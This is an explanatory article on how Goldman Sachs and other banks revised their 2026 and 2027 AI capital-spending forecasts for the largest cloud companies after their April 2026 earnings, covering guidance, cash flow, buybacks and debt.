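# How Wall Street banks revised their AI spending forecasts after the April 2026 big-technology earnings

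## What the companies announced in April 2026 and how banks forecast their spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the biggest builders of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). On 29 April 2026, all four published their results for the first three months of the year. Alphabet and Meta raised their planned 2026 spending on data centres and equipment, Microsoft gave a figure far above what analysts had assumed, and Amazon kept to the $200 billion it had announced in February. Analysts at the large Wall Street banks then revised their forecasts of the group's spending. Most predicted about $800 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion or more for 2027.

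The four companies' plans totaled between $710 billion and $725 billion. The banks' forecasts were higher, so the banks either expected the companies to exceed the plans they had just set or counted spending that those plans leave out.

### The vocabulary

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres. In forecasts of AI spending, the term nearly always covers the four companies above, and often Oracle too. A total's company set is the list of companies it includes, and it is worth checking. After the April results, The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* (2026) put the total for "five hyperscalers", including Apple, at more than $650 billion, although the other four had just announced more than that by themselves.

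Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Accountants spread the cost over the asset's useful life as a yearly charge called depreciation. On Amazon's first-quarter 2026 earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said that chips, servers and networking gear have a useful life of five to six years, and data centres thirty or more (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Over those lifespans, $30 billion of servers reduces profit by $5 billion to $6 billion a year, and $30 billion of buildings reduces it by $1 billion or less.

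Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates in a period before it pays for capital assets. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reported operating cash flow of $45.8 billion and capex of $35.7 billion for the quarter, which left free cash flow of $10.1 billion. Analysts divide capex by operating cash flow to get the cash-flow share, which was 78% for Alphabet that quarter. If the share is above 100%, a company spends more on capital assets than its business brings in, and has to borrow or use its savings. Analysts also divide capex by sales to get capital intensity, which was 32% for Alphabet in the same quarter.

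Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase paid for with debt. The companies count these leases differently in capex, and over a year such choices can shift a total by billions of dollars even if the amount of equipment stays the same. Microsoft adds the full value of a lease in the quarter when it begins. On its earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported $4.7 billion of such leases for the quarter and total capex of $31.9 billion. Meta adds only the principal it repays during the quarter, which was $0.8 billion. According to Meta (2026), purchases and lease repayments together show how much equipment the business needs. Amazon leaves finance leases out and also subtracts what it receives from asset sales and incentives. The cash-flow table in Amazon (2026) lists purchases of $44.2 billion and receipts of $1.0 billion, which gives the $43.2 billion that its finance chief called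 cash capex.

Guidance is a company's public statement of what it expects to spend or earn. Analysts publish their own forecasts of the same quantities. The consensus estimate is the average or median of those forecasts, and a house forecast is one bank's own number. A bank may print both in the same note, so they are easy to confuse.

### The April guidance and the $725 billion

| Company | 2026 capex before 29 April | 2026 capex after 29 April |
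|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion |
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | about $150 billion (one quarter's spending, times four) | about $190 billion |
| Sum of the top ends | $670 billion | $725 billion |
| Sum of the midpoints | $655 billion | $710 billion |

Amazon already had the largest plan. Its capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and its shares fell 11% in after-hours trading when it announced the plan in February (Fortune, 2026). In April, Jassy told analysts that he had no new update on capital and that the plan was "largely the same".

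Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, gave the company's $190 billion figure for calendar year 2026. The other three companies' guidance covers the same twelve months, so the four figures can be added together. Microsoft's figure is easy to mistake for a fiscal-year number, because the company's financial year runs from July to June and the April call covered the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

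Adding the top of each range gives $725 billion (190 + 145 + 200 + 190). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) reported this total, which the *Financial Times* compiled, as a 77% rise from $410 billion in 2025. Adding the midpoints gives $710 billion (185 + 135 + 200 + 190), a 73% rise. News reports mostly used the larger number and described it as what the companies plan to spend, but it is the most they said they would spend, because it assumes that Alphabet and Meta both finish the year at the top of their ranges. The midpoint total is a fairer account of the companies' plans in April.

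A few days earlier, the same calculation had given about $670 billion. Yahoo Finance's *The Only Number That Matters For 'Magnificent 7' Earnings This Week* (2026) added the high ends of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges, Amazon's full-year figure and an annualised rate for Microsoft. The website PWS lists these as $185 billion for Alphabet, $135 billion for Meta, $200 billion for Amazon and $150 billion for Microsoft. The total therefore rose by $55 billion in one evening, and Microsoft accounted for $40 billion of that.

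Alphabet and Meta's changes to their existing guidance account for only $15 billion of the $55 billion increase. The other $40 billion came from Microsoft, where Hood's statement of a $190 billion plan replaced a $150 billion figure extrapolated from past spending. The $190 billion still surprised analysts who cover Microsoft, whose average estimate for the year had been $152 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

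### Why the plans rose

Memory chips explain a large part of the increase. Jassy said that the cost of components, "particularly memory", had "skyrocketed" because demand had exceeded what manufacturers could make. Hood said that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion, including about $5 billion in the April-to-June quarter. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that most of Meta's increase came from component costs, especially memory. In its release, Meta also attributed a smaller part of the increase to extra data-centre costs for capacity it will need in later years.

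S&P Global (2026) identified Alphabet's higher investment outlook as the most notable change in the company's quarter. But Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, attributed the extra $5 billion to the purchase of Intersect, an energy and data-centre developer, which closed in March. The new range includes investment related to that deal.

Higher component prices account for $25 billion at Microsoft and more than half of Meta's $10 billion, and an acquisition accounts for Alphabet's $5 billion. Together, they explain roughly $35 billion of the $55 billion rise. The estimate is imprecise because Hood measured the $25 billion as part of the full $190 billion, not against the old run rate, which may already have included some of the price rise. Even so, the April revisions reflect less new demand for computers than the headline total suggests.

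Amazon buys memory in the same market but did not change its spending plan. Jassy said the company saw the shortage coming in late 2025 and worked with its suppliers to secure a significant amount of supply. The February figure may already have included the higher prices. Jassy also said the shortage was helping Amazon, because memory makers serve their largest customers first, so firms that run their own servers struggle to get parts and some are moving to the cloud sooner than they had intended.

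The executives talked much more about demand than about prices. Google Cloud's revenue grew 63% from a year earlier to $20.0 billion, above the $18.05 billion analysts had expected. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew 28% to $37.6 billion, compared with expected growth of 26%. Microsoft's Azure grew 40%. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand, and Hood expected Microsoft to stay short of capacity at least through 2026.

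The companies also reported very large backlogs, meaning the value of contracts that customers have signed and that the company has still to deliver:

- Microsoft had $627 billion, up 99% in a year.
- Google Cloud had $462 billion, nearly double the figure of three months before.
- AWS had $364 billion, without a later deal worth more than $100 billion with the AI developer Anthropic.

That is about $1.45 trillion, twice what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, and it is the best evidence they have that customers will pay to use the new data centres. The evidence has weaknesses, though. Without OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Microsoft's backlog grew 26% instead of 99%. Part of Google's backlog is for TPUs, its own AI chips, which it will ship to customers' data centres, so those orders are little guide to how many data centres Google itself needs. Jassy insisted that AWS's backlog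 was not just "one customer or two customers". But much of the total depends on whether a few young AI companies can pay what they have promised, over several years, out of revenue they mostly do not have yet.

### How the share prices moved

Investors reacted differently to each company's announcement. In after-hours trading on 29 April, Alphabet gained almost 7%, Meta lost more than 6% and Microsoft was flat, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon fell nearly 2% and then rose about 3%. By the opening the next morning, Alphabet was up more than 6%, while Meta was down nearly 10%, Microsoft 3.7% and Amazon 2%, according to Vanguard's *Meta shares plummet near 10% after earnings, Google skyrockets* (2026).

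The usual explanation is that Alphabet rents out its computers and Meta does not. Gerut (2026), in *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*, contrasted Meta with companies that have a cloud business to show for their spending. The midpoint of Meta's new range is nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025, and almost all of the equipment serves its own apps and models. The Next Web made the point in accounting terms, treating outside cloud sales as a sign of revenue and internal infrastructure as a cost. Dec Mullarkey of the investment firm SLC Management told the *Financial Times* that investors feared a "once capital-light money machine" was turning into a "capital-intensive incinerator".

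Meta's revenue grew 33% in the quarter, faster than AWS's, and the company credits AI with better advertising and longer viewing times. However, its accounts don't show how much of that growth came from the new equipment. When Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which signs would show that the investment was on the way to a healthy return, Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question" and said that Meta had no very precise plan for how each product would grow from month to month.

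Microsoft does not fit the explanation either, because its shares fell even though its cloud business grew 40%. The protection did not last for Alphabet. In July it raised its 2026 capex to as much as $205 billion, and its shares dropped by more than 7% (Fortune, 2026).

### From guidance to a forecast

Bank analysts usually start with a company's spending guidance, subtract what it has already spent, and ask whether the rest is believable. Karl Keirstead of the Swiss bank UBS did this on Microsoft's call. Microsoft's guidance for the year was $190 billion. Subtracting $31.9 billion for the first quarter and a little over $40 billion for the second leaves close to $120 billion for the second half, or about $60 billion a quarter. That is nearly double the rate at the start of the year, and Keirstead asked whether Microsoft could get enough components. Hood said she felt "quite good" about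 it and explained that much of the remaining work was short-term and involved installing processors and storage.

The same subtraction for all four companies, with the midpoints of their guidance, gives this:

| Company | Spent, January–March | Left for the year | Average per remaining quarter | Change from first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $35.7 billion | $149.3 billion | $49.8 billion | +39% |
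| Meta | $19.8 billion | $115.2 billion | $38.4 billion | +93% |
| Amazon | $43.2 billion | $156.8 billion | $52.3 billion | +21% |
| Microsoft | $31.9 billion | $158.1 billion | $52.7 billion | +65% |
| Total | $130.6 billion | $579.4 billion | $193.1 billion | +48% |

Meta has to increase its pace of spending the most to meet its guidance. Analysts who doubt that it can nearly double that pace will forecast spending near the bottom of its range. For Amazon, forecasts will exceed $200 billion if analysts think it can raise its pace by more than 21%.

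Past spending is a poor check on these figures when spending is rising so quickly. The $150 billion for Microsoft came from multiplying one quarter's spending by four. The same calculation for the January-to-March quarter gives $128 billion, because spending dipped in that quarter. Both results are far below $190 billion. Hood attributed the dip to the normal unevenness of construction and the timing of finance leases.

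Orders to suppliers indicate spending further ahead. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the company's contractual commitments had risen by $107 billion in a single quarter. Some of this will not become capex, because it includes multi-year contracts to rent computing power from cloud companies, and Meta books its cloud rent as a running cost. Amazon will also pay later for some equipment it has already received. The value of that unpaid equipment rose by $9.9 billion in the quarter, compared with a rise of $3.1 billion a year before. Analysts also look at suppliers' results and statements. Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) noted that results from the chip designer Nvidia and recent indications from the chip manufacturer TSMC had given few signs of a pullback before the four companies reported.

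Capex is the quantity of equipment bought multiplied by its price, so a forecast can be wrong about either. Hood told Keirstead that she had separated out the effect of higher prices partly to give a sense of volumes. Without that $25 billion, Microsoft's plan is $165 billion. If the analysts whose forecasts averaged $152 billion had assumed the old prices, $13 billion of their error came from underestimating volume and $25 billion from underestimating prices. They had probably allowed for some of the price increase, in which case the volume error was larger.

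About two thirds of Microsoft's first-quarter capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If that share holds for the year, about $127 billion of the $190 billion will go on such equipment. The same equipment would have cost about $102 billion at the old prices, which implies a price rise of roughly a quarter across everything in the server racks. A forecaster who expects memory prices to rise further in 2027, or to fall, can change a bank's total substantially without changing the number of servers.

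To produce a consensus estimate, a data company collects many such models and takes the average or median forecast for each company. Adding these forecasts together gives the total for the group. Five days before the April reports, *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026) gave the consensus from the Visible Alpha database, which was that hyperscaler capex would rise from $379 billion in 2025 to $622 billion in 2026.

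The consensus forecast sits very close to company guidance. For Meta it was nearly $125 billion, the middle of the old range. For Alphabet it was $179.3 billion, and the middle of the old range was $180 billion. When a company raises its guidance, the consensus follows almost automatically, so it will be too low for as long as companies keep raising. Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* found the same pattern at an earlier stage, when the consensus for 2026 had reached about $518 billion, 65% above where it had begun the year. Barton writes for Coatue, an investment firm, and technology investors have an interest in arguing that everyone else is too cautious. But nobody disputes that the consensus has been too low, and this gives a bank a defensible reason to publish a forecast above the companies' own numbers.

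Microsoft forecasts also differ in the period they cover, because many follow its fiscal year, which ends in June. In February, LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) used a median forecast of about $105 billion for the year to June 2026, and Otto gives $130 billion for the following year. Half of each gives about $118 billion for calendar 2026. That is well below the $152 billion average, so the two sets of forecasts are very unlikely to cover the same spending. Part of the gap may be due to the age of the February forecast. Finance leases are the more likely explanation for the rest, if the lower figures cover only cash purchases.

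The companies gave analysts much less information about 2027. Ashkenazi said Alphabet expected its capex to "significantly increase" and promised a number on a later call. Alphabet (2026) repeated the phrase to investors in June, again without a number. Jassy spoke of investing a significant amount of capital over the coming years, and Hood gave a capex figure only through December 2026. Li declined to give an outlook. She explained that Meta had kept underestimating how much computing power it needed, but that it could bring capacity online more slowly or cut spending in later years if it turned out to need less.

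Only one company gave guidance for 2027, and it didn't include a figure, so forecasts have to rely on backlogs, supplier orders and a guess about growth. The backlogs give some indication of when the companies will spend. Jassy said that AWS typically pays for land, power and equipment six to 24 months before it starts billing customers, and Alphabet expects to turn just over half of its $462 billion backlog into revenue within two years. The companies have to buy much of the equipment behind that revenue in 2026 and 2027. For the four companies to spend $1 trillion in 2027, their capex would have to grow by about 41% from the midpoints of their April guidance, after planned growth of 73% in 2026.

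## Goldman Sachs: spending as a share of cash flow

Whether spending can keep growing at that pace depends partly on whether the companies can pay for it. Goldman Sachs strategists, including Ryan Hammond and Ben Snider, have compared capex with operating cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For 2026 they mostly reported the consensus estimate rather than a Goldman forecast, so many of the figures that news reports credit to the bank are not its own. The February figures came from FactSet, a financial data company, according to Wallstreetcn's *$667 billion frenzy! Giant AI spending approaches its peak* (2026).

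### The consensus from December to May

| Date | Consensus for 2026 capex | Growth over 2025 | Cash-flow share | Implied operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before third-quarter 2025 results | $465 billion | – | – | – |
| 18 December 2025 | $527 billion | – | – | – |
| 25 February 2026 | $667 billion | 62% | 92% | $725 billion |
| 7 May 2026 | $755 billion | 83% | about 100% | about $755 billion |

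The consensus rose after every round of results. The two figures for 2025 come from Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Analysts added another $127 billion during the fourth-quarter earnings season, bringing the total to $667 billion by late February, according to Cingari's *AI Overdrive* (2026). The total reached $755 billion after the April results, according to a Goldman note of 7 May, which the Miami Herald covered in *Goldman Sachs spots a troubling big tech trend*.

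In the days after 29 April, commentators still quoted rounded February figures, $670 billion and "more than 90%" of cash flow, beside the companies' new plans. Those figures reflect only the revisions that followed the fourth-quarter results, although quoting them this way made them look like a response to the new plans. By coincidence, the four largest companies' plans before the April reports also added up to $670 billion, a total that excludes Oracle.

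Dividing expected capex by its share of cash flow gives the operating cash flow that analysts expected, which was about $725 billion in February ($667 billion ÷ 0.92) and about $755 billion in May ($755 billion ÷ 1.00). Expected spending rose by $88 billion (13%), while expected cash flow rose by about $30 billion (4%). The cash flow increase is a rough figure. "About 100%" could mean 97% or 103%, so the increase could be anywhere from $8 billion to $53 billion, which is still less than the increase in spending. Expected free cash flow fell from roughly $58 billion to about zero.

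Cash flow lags behind spending partly because some of the extra spending covers higher component prices, which bring in no more revenue. Amazon also has a lead time of up to two years, so much of what it buys in 2026 will earn money in 2027 or later. An investment can therefore take up 100% of one year's cash flow and still be profitable, though this does not show that it will be.

The speed of the change also surprised Goldman. In February, the consensus had capex growth slowing from 73% in 2025 to 62% in 2026. Goldman expected some further upward revisions, with an upside case of $700 billion to $725 billion. Its strategists also thought growth would start to slow in the second half of the year, which would let investors see when free cash flow would stop falling and return to valuing the companies on their earnings. Ten weeks later, the consensus was $30 billion above the top of Goldman's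 upside case, and analysts expected growth to accelerate to 83%.

At a share of 100%, the five companies have nothing left for dividends, buybacks or acquisitions unless they borrow or use their savings. Goldman found that even a 92% share exceeded that of the dot-com boom in the late 1990s. Arete Research, a London firm that studies technology companies, also projected that capex would take nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

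Cash flow differs widely among the companies in the group. According to Langer (2026), in *Goldman*, Morgan Stanley expected free cash flow in 2026 to be flat or negative at Amazon and Meta and clearly positive at Alphabet and Microsoft, and Oracle's was already negative in 2025. Because one company's spare cash does not fund another's spending, some of the five will have to borrow even if the group's total spending stays below 100% of its cash flow.

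### Buybacks and debt

A buyback is a company's purchase of its own shares, which gives each remaining share a larger part of the profit. In the first three months of 2026, the five companies spent 64% less on buybacks than a year earlier, after cutting them by 15% over the whole of 2025. According to the 7 May note, buybacks took about 15% of the group's total cash spending, compared with an average of 27% from 2017 to 2022. Cingari gives a steeper fall, from 43% at the start of 2023 to 16%, but as a share of cash flow rather than cash spending.

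Companies can stop buybacks without breaking a contract or closing a building, so it makes sense that they cut them first. Goldman found the same pattern across the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When a common measure of uncertainty about economic policy rises by 100 points, buybacks have tended to fall by about 20% and total cash spending by about 10%. After a 64% cut, though, the companies can save at most the remaining 36% of what they spent on buybacks.

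Some of the hyperscalers' spending reaches shareholders through buybacks by their chip suppliers. Nvidia and Broadcom bought back $52 billion of their own shares in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2024. Goldman still expected total S&P 500 buybacks to grow by only 3% in 2026, compared with 33% for the index's capex. The five hyperscalers accounted for 32% of the index's capex in 2025. If their spending rises by 83%, they would account for about 27 of the 33 percentage points of growth.

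The note was more reassuring about debt. The five companies' combined net debt (what they owe minus their cash and similar assets) rose from $69 billion at the start of 2025 to $206 billion. That was 0.3 times their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), so less than four months of such earnings would repay it.

EBITDA leaves out depreciation, so it is a generous measure for companies that buy a lot of servers. These companies have to keep replacing their servers to stay in business. As their stock of AI equipment grows, EBITDA will overstate how much they can spend on repaying debt.

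Morgan Stanley's analysts used less flattering measures. Langer reported that they found gross leverage, which ignores the companies' cash, had doubled from 0.9 in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8. The difference from Goldman's 0.3 seems too big for cash alone to explain. Net debt of $206 billion at 0.3 times EBITDA implies EBITDA of about $690 billion. Gross debt of 1.8 times that would be more than $1.2 trillion, so the companies would need about $1 trillion in cash to bring net debt down to $206 billion. The two banks probably also treat leases differently, or Morgan Stanley may average the companies' ratios, which would give heavily indebted Oracle as much weight as Alphabet.

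Morgan Stanley also counted about $1.8 trillion of commitments that do not yet appear on balance sheets as debt. Of this, $982 billion was for purchases, including Nvidia's, and $822 billion was for leases that had not started. Many of these contracts are for equipment that will appear in future capex, so adding the full amount to net debt would be wrong. The contracts still make it harder for the companies to cut back, so a hyperscaler with large signed orders has less freedom than a low leverage ratio of 0.3 suggests.

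On balance, the companies were in no danger of failing to pay their debts in May 2026, but they would now have to use borrowing or savings to fund any increase in capex beyond the growth in their cash flow. Hammond's team had made a similar point in November 2025, saying that leverage was still small but that a continued shift towards debt "would increase the macro risks" of the AI build-out (Fortune, 2025).

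### The June forecasts for 2027

On 10 June, Hammond's team published its own forecast for AI spending in 2027. The consensus was about $920 billion, which implied that growth would fall from 84% in 2026 to 22% in 2027. *Goldman Sachs says the AI boom is bigger than investors think* (Tan, 2026) reported that the team called the consensus "too conservative" and estimated about $1.1 trillion, with a high-end scenario of $1.4 trillion.

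The May note had put the group's operating cash flow for 2027 at $980 billion. Set against that figure, the three totals look like this:

| 2027 capex | Growth over 2026 | Cash-flow share | Operating cash flow minus capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| $920 billion (consensus) | 22% | 94% | +$60 billion |
| $1.1 trillion (Goldman's estimate) | 45% | 112% | –$120 billion |
| $1.4 trillion (Goldman's upper case) | 89% | 143% | –$420 billion |

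The consensus was the only one of the three spending forecasts that the companies could pay for out of their own cash. The consensus was also for their operating cash flow to grow by about 30% in a year, from $755 billion to $980 billion. If cash flow grew by 20% instead, it would reach about $906 billion, slightly less than the consensus forecast for spending.

Goldman reached $1.4 trillion in two ways. In May, its strategists calculated that if spending grew as fast in 2027 as in 2026, by 83%, it would rise from $755 billion to $1.38 trillion. In June, they estimated how much money the companies could raise by adding their cash flow to the amount of debt that the investment-grade bond market, which serves financially strong borrowers, could absorb. The total was also about $1.4 trillion, according to Langer. The agreement doesn't make the number more likely, because the May calculation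 assumes a repeat of an exceptional year and the June one gives the most the companies could fund.

Some headlines omitted this distinction. The Chinese article *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, by 龙, explains both scenarios correctly, but its title presents $1.4 trillion as Goldman's forecast.

The upper case would leave the companies with moderate debt but require a lot of money from lenders. If the companies stopped all dividends and buybacks, borrowing another $420 billion would raise their net debt to about $630 billion, or 0.9 times the EBITDA implied by the May figures. In November 2025, Goldman thought the group could theoretically carry $700 billion of extra debt, even without Oracle, which is more than the $420 billion needed here. However, Guy LeBas of the wealth manager Janney told Fortune that the American corporate bond market grows by $600 billion to $800 billion a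 year, so the five companies would need more than half of that growth.

*Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that capital spending by the same five companies had grown 70% a year since the AI model GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It used a consistent measure based on the companies' financial filings, including new finance leases, and projected $770 billion for 2026 if the trend continued. Another year at 70% would bring the total to about $1.3 trillion in 2027. Goldman's $1.1 trillion therefore implies a marked slowdown, while its upper case would require growth well above the trend.

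### How good the premises are

Hammond's team based the $1.1 trillion figure on earlier technology booms. Hyperscaler capex would reach roughly that amount if additional AI investment rose to 2% to 3% of GDP, as investment in railways and cars once did.

The historical range is wide enough to include the consensus. In August, Goldman's economists measured AI investment by subtracting what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022, before the boom. They estimated $581 billion for the United States in 2026, or 1.8% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion (Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026)). Between 2% and 3% of that is $650 billion to $970 billion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts 2022 spending at $159 billion, and adding that back gives hyperscaler capex of about $0.8 trillion to $1.13 trillion.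 If Hammond's team defined additional investment in the same way, $1.1 trillion is near the top of the historical range and $920 billion is in the middle, so the range is no reason to prefer the higher number.

Goldman has also changed its benchmark. In December, it described the peaks of earlier booms as 1.5% of GDP or more, and calculated that hyperscaler capex would need to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecom boom of the late 1990s. By June it was using peaks of 2% to 3% for comparison, and by August peaks of 2% to 5%. These statements can all be true, since each boom had a different peak, but a range from 1.5% to 5% can fit almost any forecast. The comparison is still useful for showing that $1.1 trillion would not be unprecedented for an economy of this size.

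Goldman's evidence from customers was stronger. Goldman noted that the combined backlog of signed orders at Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS had risen from $358 billion to $832 billion in six months. A 22% rise in capex looks low when orders have more than doubled. Goldman also expected demand for computing power to exceed supply until at least the second half of 2027.

In September, another Goldman team, under Eric Sheridan, tested whether such orders could pay for the equipment. It covered six companies, the usual five and SpaceX, and estimated that they would spend $1.73 trillion on AI in 2026 and 2027. To earn a 15% return on invested capital, they would need about $1.42 trillion of revenue from that equipment between 2028 and 2030, as 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, reported. The yearly sum has three parts:

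- Depreciation is about $276 billion. This spreads $1.21 trillion of computing equipment over five years and $518 billion of land and buildings over fifteen.
- Running costs are about $34 billion. At $42 billion per gigawatt, the money buys about 41 gigawatts of capacity, and each gigawatt costs $836 million a year to run.
- Profit before interest and tax is about $164 billion, which leaves about $130 billion after tax.

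Together these come to about $474 billion a year. The result depends heavily on how the team measured the return. A profit of $130 billion is a 15% return on half of the $1.73 trillion. Using half would be reasonable if the average piece of equipment is halfway through its life. A 15% return on the full amount would require twice the profit and about $1.9 trillion of revenue over the three years.

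The lifespan of the chips matters just as much. If computing equipment lasted three years instead of five, depreciation would rise by about $160 billion a year, and the companies would need about a third more revenue to earn the same profit. Goldman calculated that covering depreciation and running costs, with no return, would take $920 billion over three years. This fits the estimate Hammond's team published the same month that breaking even would take about $300 billion a year in AI revenue.

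AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had a combined backlog of $1.69 trillion by the middle of 2026. Goldman found that the revenue the three companies need from their new equipment in 2028 to 2030 equals 59% of that backlog. The bank said the comparison may be conservative because it assumes the backlog stops growing. But the comparison is generous in other ways, because much of Alphabet's April backlog will have become revenue before 2028. Revenue from the backlog also has to cover equipment the companies bought before 2026, and the backlog includes some contracts unrelated to the cloud. Goldman warned about the dependence on a few AI developers, which need continued access to investors' money.

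The forecast for AI use is the weakest of the premises. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually charge for their models by the token. Goldman predicted that token use would rise 24-fold by 2030, to 120 quadrillion a month, mainly because businesses would adopt agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. To make this forecast, its analysts simulated typical uses, such as booking travel or answering a customer-service call, and counted the tokens. This is a sensible way to estimate how many tokens one task needs, but it is little help in predicting how many businesses will hand such tasks to an agent.

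The computing cost of each token has been falling, so a 24-fold rise in tokens also does not require a 24-fold rise in spending. If that cost fell by about half every year until 2030, the companies could process all the extra tokens without spending more than they do now. Goldman has used the falling cost as an argument for higher profits, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Predicts AI Agents Will Increase Tech Cash Flow*. In the June note, Goldman instead stressed that higher component prices raise the capex needed for a given number of tokens. The forecast depends on which of these two effects is larger. The June estimate is most likely to hold if the cost per token falls slowly or if cheaper tokens lead customers to use many more of them.

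The note's evidence on adoption was mixed. On first-quarter earnings calls, 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity, but only 11% quantified a specific gain, up from 10% a quarter earlier, and only 2% quantified the effect on their earnings, up from 1%. In a survey, only 12.6% of people used AI every day, up two percentage points from a year before. Some businesses had also started to worry about the cost, and Uber had used up its annual AI budget in one quarter.

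These figures weaken the forecast less than they seem to. One employee who directs several agents can use more tokens than hundreds of people who ask a chatbot an occasional question, so token use can grow quickly while the number of daily users barely changes. Uber's overspending is also a sign of heavy demand. The survey and the earnings calls don't establish whether customers will keep paying once they have compared the costs with the benefits, and the companies' cash flow after 2027 depends on that.

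Even if demand is as strong as Goldman expects, the companies may not be able to build fast enough. Goldman's June note listed delayed data centres and shortages of memory, power and labour, and treated these as bigger obstacles than money. Because shortages also raise prices, capex could reach $1.1 trillion but buy fewer new computers than it would without them. Investors may also limit spending. Oracle's shares fell by more than 8% the day after Goldman's note, when the company reported higher capex than analysts had expected, according to gmt8press' *Goldman Sachs calls the market too conservative!*.

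By late September, the consensus for 2027 had risen to Goldman's June estimate of $1.1 trillion, but Hammond's team had by then raised its own forecast to $1.2 trillion (Eastmoney's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026)). The new forecast was 54% more than the $800 billion the team expected for 2026, though it warned that growing financing needs and limits on infrastructure could slow later growth (Sina Finance's *高盛：美国五大超大规模云服务商将在2027年将人工智能基础设施支出提高54%* (2026)). The gap between Goldman and the consensus shrank from $180 billion to $100 billion. The team was right that other analysts would raise their estimates, but its 2027 forecast can't be checked until the companies have spent the money.

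### The $5.3 trillion and $7.6 trillion totals

Two much larger Goldman figures appeared in the weeks after the April results: $5.3 trillion for four companies and $7.6 trillion for the whole industry. Different parts of Goldman produced them by different methods, and they cover different periods, although investingLive presented both as covering the same five years.

| | $5.3 trillion | $7.6 trillion |
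|---|---|---|
| Published | 2 June 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
| Who spends | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | The whole AI industry |
| Years | Fiscal 2025 to 2030 | 2026 to 2031 |
| What it counts | All capex | AI chips, data centres and power |
| Status | House forecast | Scenario |
| Includes the April increases | Yes | No |

Goldman's $5.3 trillion forecast covers the four companies' combined capex. The forecast was $4.5 trillion before the first-quarter results, according to Reuters (2026). The companies raised their own 2026 plans by only about $55 billion in April, so most of the extra $800 billion must come from Goldman's forecasts for later years.

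The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $710 billion for 2026, which leaves $4.2 trillion of the total for 2027 to 2030, or about $1.05 trillion a year. To reach the total, capex would have to rise by almost half in 2027 but could then stay flat. Vanguard shows a similar pattern in the consensus forecasts, which are about $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. The September forecast from Sheridan's team was higher, at $4.14 trillion for 2028 to 2030, or $1.38 trillion a year, although it includes Oracle and SpaceX.

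The $7.6 trillion figure comes from *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026). Lee and Greenbaum work at the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which is separate from the bank's research department, and they describe the figure as a scenario, not a forecast. They estimate total spending on computing from Nvidia's expected sales to data centres, assuming that Nvidia receives 75% of that spending. They then use the total to work out how many chips the industry will buy, how much electricity those chips need, and what the buildings and power plants will cost.

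For example, $1 billion buys about 12,400 chips at $80,500 each, including the surrounding equipment. The chips need about 45 megawatts, at 3,000 watts each plus a fifth more for cooling and other overheads. A data centre of that size costs up to $670 million, at $15 million per megawatt, and new power supply costs about $110 million. Lee and Greenbaum then reduce the building cost because some of the chips will go into existing sites. Their yearly total grows from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

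The scenario is most sensitive to how long chips last. If companies replace them after four years instead of six, they have to buy more over the same period, and the total changes by hundreds of billions of dollars. The scenario also depends on the cost of data centres, for which Lee and Greenbaum tested values from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt.

The two totals are comparable only for the years they share, 2026 to 2030. Removing 2025 lowers the $5.3 trillion to about $4.9 trillion, and removing 2031 lowers the $7.6 trillion to about $6 trillion. The difference is then about $1.1 trillion, not $2.3 trillion. Even this isn't a good estimate of what the rest of the industry will spend, because the four companies' capex includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

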